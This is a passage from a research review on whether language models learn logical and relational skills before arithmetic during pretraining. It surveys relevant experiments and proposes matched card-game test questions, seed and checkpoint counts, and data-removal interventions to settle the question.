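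*Logic Before Language* reports a much larger experiment that used real logical inference. The researchers collected 247 rules from three branches of logic and generated derivations from them. Given "G or W", "if G then X" and "if W then X", the model might have to produce X as the next step. A model with 254 million parameters trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of these derivations, and then on roughly 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Between the two stages, the researchers replaced the vectors for the logical symbols with new ones for words, so only the layers between input and output carried over from the first stage.

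They compared this model with one that had no first stage and with two that were first trained on other abstract sequences. They tested the models on 17 tasks from Liu and colleagues' list.

| First stage | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and other operations on lists | 76.8% |

The model first trained on logic reached an average of 80 percent across the 17 tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model with no first stage. The tasks include copying, plurals, pronouns and finding a fact in a sentence. None tests arithmetic or the words "and", "or" or "if", which limits the support this result gives for learning logic first.

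The researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with a first stage reached 80 percent. If they applied this rule to the whole list of tasks, no such model reached 80 percent on sums like 5 + 3 or on judging "A and B" in English, even after billions of tokens of formal logic. In that case, the experiment can't show whether logic helped with arithmetic, because no model learned enough arithmetic to compare.

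The average is also fragile. One task has a single question, and two others, which ask about what happened before or after what, have six questions each. If all 17 tasks count equally, the single question is worth

$$\frac{100}{17} \approx 5.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is most of the 7.1-point lead over the model that started with brackets. Each model also had only one full training run.

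Training on logic first did not greatly change the order in which the model learned the other tasks. Across the 14 tasks available for comparison, the rank correlation between its order and the order without a first stage was 0.80. The correlation between the orders after logic and after brackets was lower, at 0.56. These figures are rough because there was only one run per model and so few tasks, but they suggest that a first stage can speed up the learning of many skills without changing their order much.

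### Worked sums in Indonesian

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, describe a different sequence, with language first and calculation later. They trained a model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 arithmetic problems written in Indonesian, with numbers of up to three digits. Each solution followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry arises. To add 47 and 38, one adds the tens digits to get 7, then the ones digits to get 15, and carries the 1 to change the 7 to 8, which gives 85.

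The loss fell steeply at first, then more slowly. Lumbantobing and Situngkir interpret the steep part as the model learning the structure of the language. In the middle phase, accuracy on new problems rose from under 10 percent to about 60, and it ended above 80.

The training data made roughly this order almost inevitable. Every example was a question and solution written in words, and the same phrases recurred in thousands of solutions. Such phrases are easy to predict, so learning them lowers the loss quickly. The model also had to produce the wording of a solution before it could give an answer, and one wrong digit could make that answer wrong. If a solution contains six small calculations with independent errors, raising accuracy on each from about 68 to 92 percent raises the share of correct answers from 10 to 60 percent. The model could therefore have been doing much of the arithmetic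 before its answers were right. The experiment did not test language separately, and a training run on sums without words would be needed to see whether the wording helped at all.

Lumbantobing and Situngkir prevented the model from attending to particular parts of its own working. Even before accuracy rose, hiding a number that the next step depended on did more damage than hiding an irrelevant one. The model had learned which earlier results to use while it was still getting many single-digit calculations wrong. One could call this learning relations before arithmetic, but the solutions spelled out how the steps were connected in nearly the same way every time, so the model did not have to discover those connections.

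Lumbantobing and Situngkir's model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division. The method for division uses multiplication, but they did not train a model without multiplication, so their results don't show whether it is a prerequisite for division.

### Arithmetic first, then logic

None of these experiments trained a model on arithmetic first and then tested its logic. When Both and colleagues trained models on one task before another, the second task was always addition. The two studies of logic-like training also started with the logic and tested other skills afterwards.

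Evidence that logic helps arithmetic would not establish an order between them without a test of whether arithmetic also helps logic. Suppose that a model needs 100 billion tokens to learn addition alone and 70 billion after practice with logic. If practice with addition also reduced the tokens needed for logic from 100 billion to 70 billion, each skill would help the other equally, and a model could start with either. An order would follow only if the help were much greater in one direction. The logical tasks would need to be fairly hard, because if a model learns "A and B" almost at once, practice with addition can't speed that up much.

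## What evidence would settle the question

None of the studies so far has tested the same checkpoints on matched relational, logical and arithmetic questions, with many seeds and more than one data mixture. A study that did so could test all four readings of the claim. Much of the work could use public checkpoints, without new training, and the main thing missing is a suitable set of questions.

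### A matched triple

Every question could start with "Ann has card 7 and Ben has card 9. One of them won." A clue would follow, then the words "The winner is", which the model would complete with a name.

| Family | Clue | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | The winner's card is higher than 8. | Ben |
| Logical | The winner's card is not the 7. | Ben |
| Arithmetic | The winner's card is 4 plus 5. | Ben |

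Each clue has seven words and requires one operation, and the model then has to look up who holds the card. Guessing between the two names gives 50 percent accuracy in every family. The answer is always a player's name, so it stays one word long however large the numbers get. With cards 63 and 65, for example, the arithmetic clue could be "31 plus 34".

Adding a third player makes two-step questions possible. If Ann has card 5, Ben card 7 and Cal card 9, the clues to Ben's card could be "higher than 6 and lower than 8" for relations, "not the 5 and not the 9" for logic, and "2 plus 4 plus 1" for arithmetic. The tester can then compare the three skills on questions with the same number of steps, a comparison missing from Liu and colleagues' account of the order.

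Two clues of equal length can still split into different numbers of tokens. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) paired prompts with the same number of tokens and filtered them separately for each model family, and the same filter would work here.

"Not" and "than" are far more common in ordinary text than "plus", and researchers can't remove this difference because the words are part of the skills being tested. But they can count how often each word appears in the training text up to each checkpoint, as Chan and colleagues did with countries, and check whether those counts track when each skill emerges. The size of the numbers also affects addition much more than negation, so the study should cover several ranges of numbers.

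Existing question sets could supplement the card questions, since an order that held only for questions about cards would be of little use. *Beyond Language* (2026) covers 18 concepts, including arithmetic, logical and relational ones, each in six forms, including English, French and Python. However, its questions are not matched for difficulty. One relational question, who is greatest if A > B and B > C, takes one inference, while one arithmetic question, (7 + 3) × 4 − 8/2, takes four operations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) has 1,000 sums in symbols and 1,000 syllogisms in logical notation, with versions of both in words.

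A single triple also says little about whole families. The logical questions should cover "or" and "if" as well as "not", and the arithmetic ones subtraction and multiplication. Suppose that the study has five logical and five arithmetic operations. If the ten came in random order, the probability that one family would be entirely ahead of the other is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{2}{252} \approx 0.8\%$$

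so a clean separation would be real evidence for an order of families.

### What counts as competence

Each question has a second version in which the players swap cards. The two versions contain the same words but have opposite answers, so a model that only uses which words occur gets exactly one of them right. Other versions test for other shortcuts.

| Shortcut | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Choose the first name | The twin question |
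| Choose the higher card | "is lower than 8", "is not the 9", "is 4 plus 3" |
| Choose the card that the clue leaves out | "is indeed the 7" |
| Work out only whether the sum is odd or even | Every sum, since both cards are odd |

The clue "is indeed the 7" also serves as a control because it requires only the lookup. A checkpoint that fails it may still be able to add, but this test would not detect that.

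The questions should also use names and numbers that don't appear in the prompt's solved examples, and some should give the clue before the cards. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that language models often solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure, and that people do too, so requiring a perfect score on every version would be too strict. A reasonable criterion is 75 percent on each version separately, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

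Reblitz-Richardson used a stricter test of generalization, training probes on three kinds of sentence and testing them on a fourth that shared almost no cue words with the others. In a similar test with prompts, the solved examples could use "4 plus 5" and the test question "5 more than 4", so that matching the wording of the examples would not help.

A model might still meet all these criteria by using an unforeseen shortcut, so the last criterion is a causal test. The tester runs the prompts with "4 plus 5" and "4 plus 3", which differ in one number, and copies the output of one model component from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Ben to Ann, that component carries information about the sum. The other prompt families have equally close pairs, such as "higher" and "lower", or "not the 7" and "not the 9".

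This test also needs the control question. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled attention heads that it had linked to three parts of deduction, and the models' reasoning accuracy fell almost to zero. But in one of its examples, the damaged model could no longer read the facts in the prompt, which would make it fail nearly any task. If disabling a component also makes the model fail the control question, "is indeed the 7", the component is probably part of the lookup rather than the logic.

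### How many questions, checkpoints and seeds

With $n$ independent questions and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error of a test score is 2.5 points with 400 questions and 14 points with 12. Suppose a skill's onset is the point where accuracy reaches 75 percent, and accuracy is rising there by one point per billion tokens. With 400 questions, the standard error at that point is 2.2 points, enough to shift the estimated onset by about 2 billion tokens. With 12 questions, it is 12.5 points, enough to shift the estimate by more than 12 billion.

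Checkpoints should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because early skills can appear within a few billion tokens of each other. Sixty-one checkpoints cover the range from 100 million to 100 billion tokens if each comes after about 12 percent more tokens than the last. If two skills first appear between the same two checkpoints, the run gives no evidence about which came first.

If either order were equally likely, the probability that all of $n$ runs would agree on one is $2/2^n$:

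| Runs without a tie | Probability that all agree by luck |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 2/1,024, or 0.2% |

Requiring all ten runs to agree is rather strict. If each run had a 90 percent chance of learning logic first, all ten would do so only 35 percent of the time, but at least nine would do so 74 percent of the time. Requiring at least nine to agree is a better criterion, because luck alone would still rarely produce that result.

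### What the PolyPythias runs could show now

Van der Wal and colleagues have already released training runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes and 154 checkpoints per run. Testing every checkpoint on 2,800 questions (400 per family at one step, 400 per family at two steps, and 400 controls) would require about 22 million prompts. At 150 tokens each, they would take less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a single 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens.

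The weakness of these runs is that the models are small. They have at most 410 million parameters, and every size scored near chance on LogiQA and the pronoun test WinoGrande. They may well learn "not the 7" and never learn "4 plus 5". That would put logic first in those runs, but it could not show how much later arithmetic would come. If the models learned neither, the runs would provide no evidence about the order.

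Average accuracy also fell between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every model size except 410 million parameters, so a model that passes a test at one checkpoint may fail it later. If the order of learning varied between seeds, nobody could tell whether the initial weights or the training batches caused this, because each seed changes both.

Better material exists, but it is not public. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture ten times, on 210 billion tokens each time, but had not released the 21 intermediate checkpoints. *EvoLM* has released more than 100 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, sizes at which arithmetic is more likely to appear. But it was designed to compare choices at different stages of training, so its models cannot replace ten runs that differ only in seed.

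### Existing models with mathematics left out

One of the interventions already exists in rough form. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 data mixtures, at 14 sizes and with three seeds, and published more than 30,000 checkpoints. One mixture leaves out code, and another leaves out both code and mathematics. Comparing models trained on these two mixtures shows how removing the mathematical sources affects logical and relational skills.

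The test would be weak for arithmetic, because leaving out the mathematical sources does not remove the many sums on web pages. Three seeds are also too few to establish an order of learning. The largest models, with about 1 billion parameters, scored too poorly on two common mathematics benchmarks for accuracy to distinguish good data mixtures from bad ones.

A continuous score could help with the last problem, because it could reveal a slight preference for the right answer before accuracy clearly rises. Magnusson and colleagues used several such scores, including the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. On the card questions, this would be the probability of "Ben" minus the probability of "Ann". The final accuracy of their largest models varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some mixtures. This is about the same as the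 sampling error with 400 questions, so asking thousands of questions would help little without more training runs.

### Changing the share of each skill

New training runs could start from a base mixture that gives models a chance to learn all three skills. A reasonable base is ordinary text plus 0.1 percent of training data for each skill. That share was enough for Chan and colleagues' small models to learn country comparisons, but a pilot run would have to confirm that it is enough here.

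The study needs seven more conditions. In three, the researchers raise the added text for one family to 1 percent. In another three, they leave out one family's added text and filter that skill out of the ordinary text as far as they can. In the last, they remove the same amount of text at random to measure the harm from removing text alone.

The added text should not resemble the test, or the model could memorize the answers. At 0.1 percent of 100 billion training tokens, the added text would be 100 million tokens, or 5 million sums of 20 tokens each. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so the model would see each sum about 600 times. The researchers should withhold a fifth of the pairs from the added text, as Chan and colleagues did with countries, and word the sums differently from the test.

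The results also depend on what replaces the removed text. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) left out one source at a time and found that a code collection helped with predicting mathematics more than a mathematics collection helped with predicting code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained with code scored 14 percent lower on average on mathematics benchmarks than models trained without it. These findings may conflict partly because the measures differ. But the second experiment also kept the total number of tokens fixed, so leaving out code made room for more of everything else. An experiment that removes logic should therefore replace it with ordinary text that has passed the same filter, not with extra arithmetic.

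### Can anyone remove logic from ordinary text?

The best current method filters training data token by token. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine while keeping related subjects such as biology. They trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens, then applied either loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model still reads the marked tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read them.

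Removal left a model with 1.8 billion parameters no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of only about 30, partly because medical passages also occur in documents about other things.

Logic is much harder to hide from a model than medicine, which has its own vocabulary. "And" alone makes up nearly 3 percent of English text, and removing every "and", "or", "if" and "not" would break the grammar. Masking the loss on these words wouldn't hide the logic, because the model could still read them and learn what follows from them.

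It would make more sense to mask conclusions. In the text "The key is upstairs or in the car. It isn't upstairs, so it must be in the car," the token to mask is the last word, because predicting it rewards the model for drawing the inference. In a sum such as "47 + 38 = 85", it is the 85.

A program can find most written sums, but it may miss sentences that give some practice in addition without stating a sum, such as one about someone who was born in 1950 and died in 2010 at 60. Inferences are much harder to find reliably because many have no marker such as "so". Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem even for medicine. Their classifier finds tokens about medicine, but some tokens that improve medical skill may not look medical. A small increase in the rate of labeling errors also made their filter noticeably less effective.

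A model could instead rewrite the text to remove the inferences. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite mathematical web text for training. The passage about the key could become "The key is in the car", which keeps the fact and drops the inference. Because rewriting also changes the style, the comparison run would need text rewritten by the same model with the inferences left in.

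With either method, researchers have to check that the removal worked. The experiment tests whether arithmetic needs logic only if the model fails the logical questions or learns to answer them much later than usual. If no filter achieves this without ruining the model, researchers may be unable to test for that dependence with ordinary text, and small models trained on artificial tasks would remain the best evidence.

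### What each result would mean

The table lists the predictions of five explanations for the reported order. In it, "logic" covers both logical and relational skills, which the study would analyse separately.

| Explanation | Matched questions, base mixture | Ten times the added arithmetic | Logic removed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed family order | Logic first at one step and at two | Logic still first | No clear prediction | Arithmetic first in nine of ten runs |
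| Difficulty | One step before two; little gap between families | Steps still set the order | Arithmetic on time | Two-step logic before one-step sums |
| Data frequency | The more frequent skill first | Arithmetic moves ahead | Arithmetic on time | Arithmetic no earlier despite the extra text |
| Prerequisite | Logic first | Arithmetic earlier, but not before logic | Arithmetic late or never | Arithmetic on time in a model that fails at logic |
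| Measurement artefact | No gap | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | A gap that survives matched answers and several thresholds |

More than one explanation could be partly right. For instance, models might learn arithmetic earlier when trained on more arithmetic text, but still after logic. Both the prerequisite explanation and a weak effect of frequency would allow this result, so the runs without logic would be needed to distinguish them. Relations and logic could also affect arithmetic differently. In the ListOps experiments, practice with maxima and medians helped small models learn addition, so removing comparisons might delay arithmetic even if removing "not" and "if" did not.

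Training runs without arithmetic text are as important as runs without logic text, because they test whether learning logic also depends on arithmetic. If removing random text delayed both skills as much as these targeted removals did, the delays would not be due to the missing logic or arithmetic in particular.

### Which parts need new training?

| Reading | Possible with existing checkpoints | Needs new runs |
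|---|---|---|
| Logic came first in observed runs | The whole test, on Pythia, OLMo, Amber and Crystal | None |
| The families come in that order | Matched questions on the same models and on PolyPythias | Ten seeds at 1 billion parameters or more |
| Logic is a prerequisite | Only the effect of less mathematics on logic | Runs with one skill removed |
| The order holds for any data mixture | The 25 mixtures of *DataDecide* | Runs with a larger share of one skill |

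Eight conditions with ten seeds each make 80 runs, and the ten base runs would also serve for the second reading. A common estimate of training computation is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For a model of the largest *DataDecide* size, this gives

$$6 \times (1.18 \times 10^9) \times (100 \times 10^9) \approx 7 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. Magnusson and colleagues trained 75 models of this size, along with many smaller ones, and the whole project took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The 80 new runs should cost somewhat less than that, which is within reach of a large laboratory or a well-funded institute but not of most university groups.

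The existing checkpoints are a sensible place to start, because they could refute most of the claim without new training. They would do so if, for most operations and in several model series, a model reliably answers the matched sums while it is still guessing on the logical questions. That result would show that the families do not come in the claimed order, that logic is not a strict prerequisite for those sums, and that the order does not hold for every mixture. The opposite result would leave open whether logic is a strict prerequisite and whether the order holds for every mixture, and only the new runs could test those questions properly.
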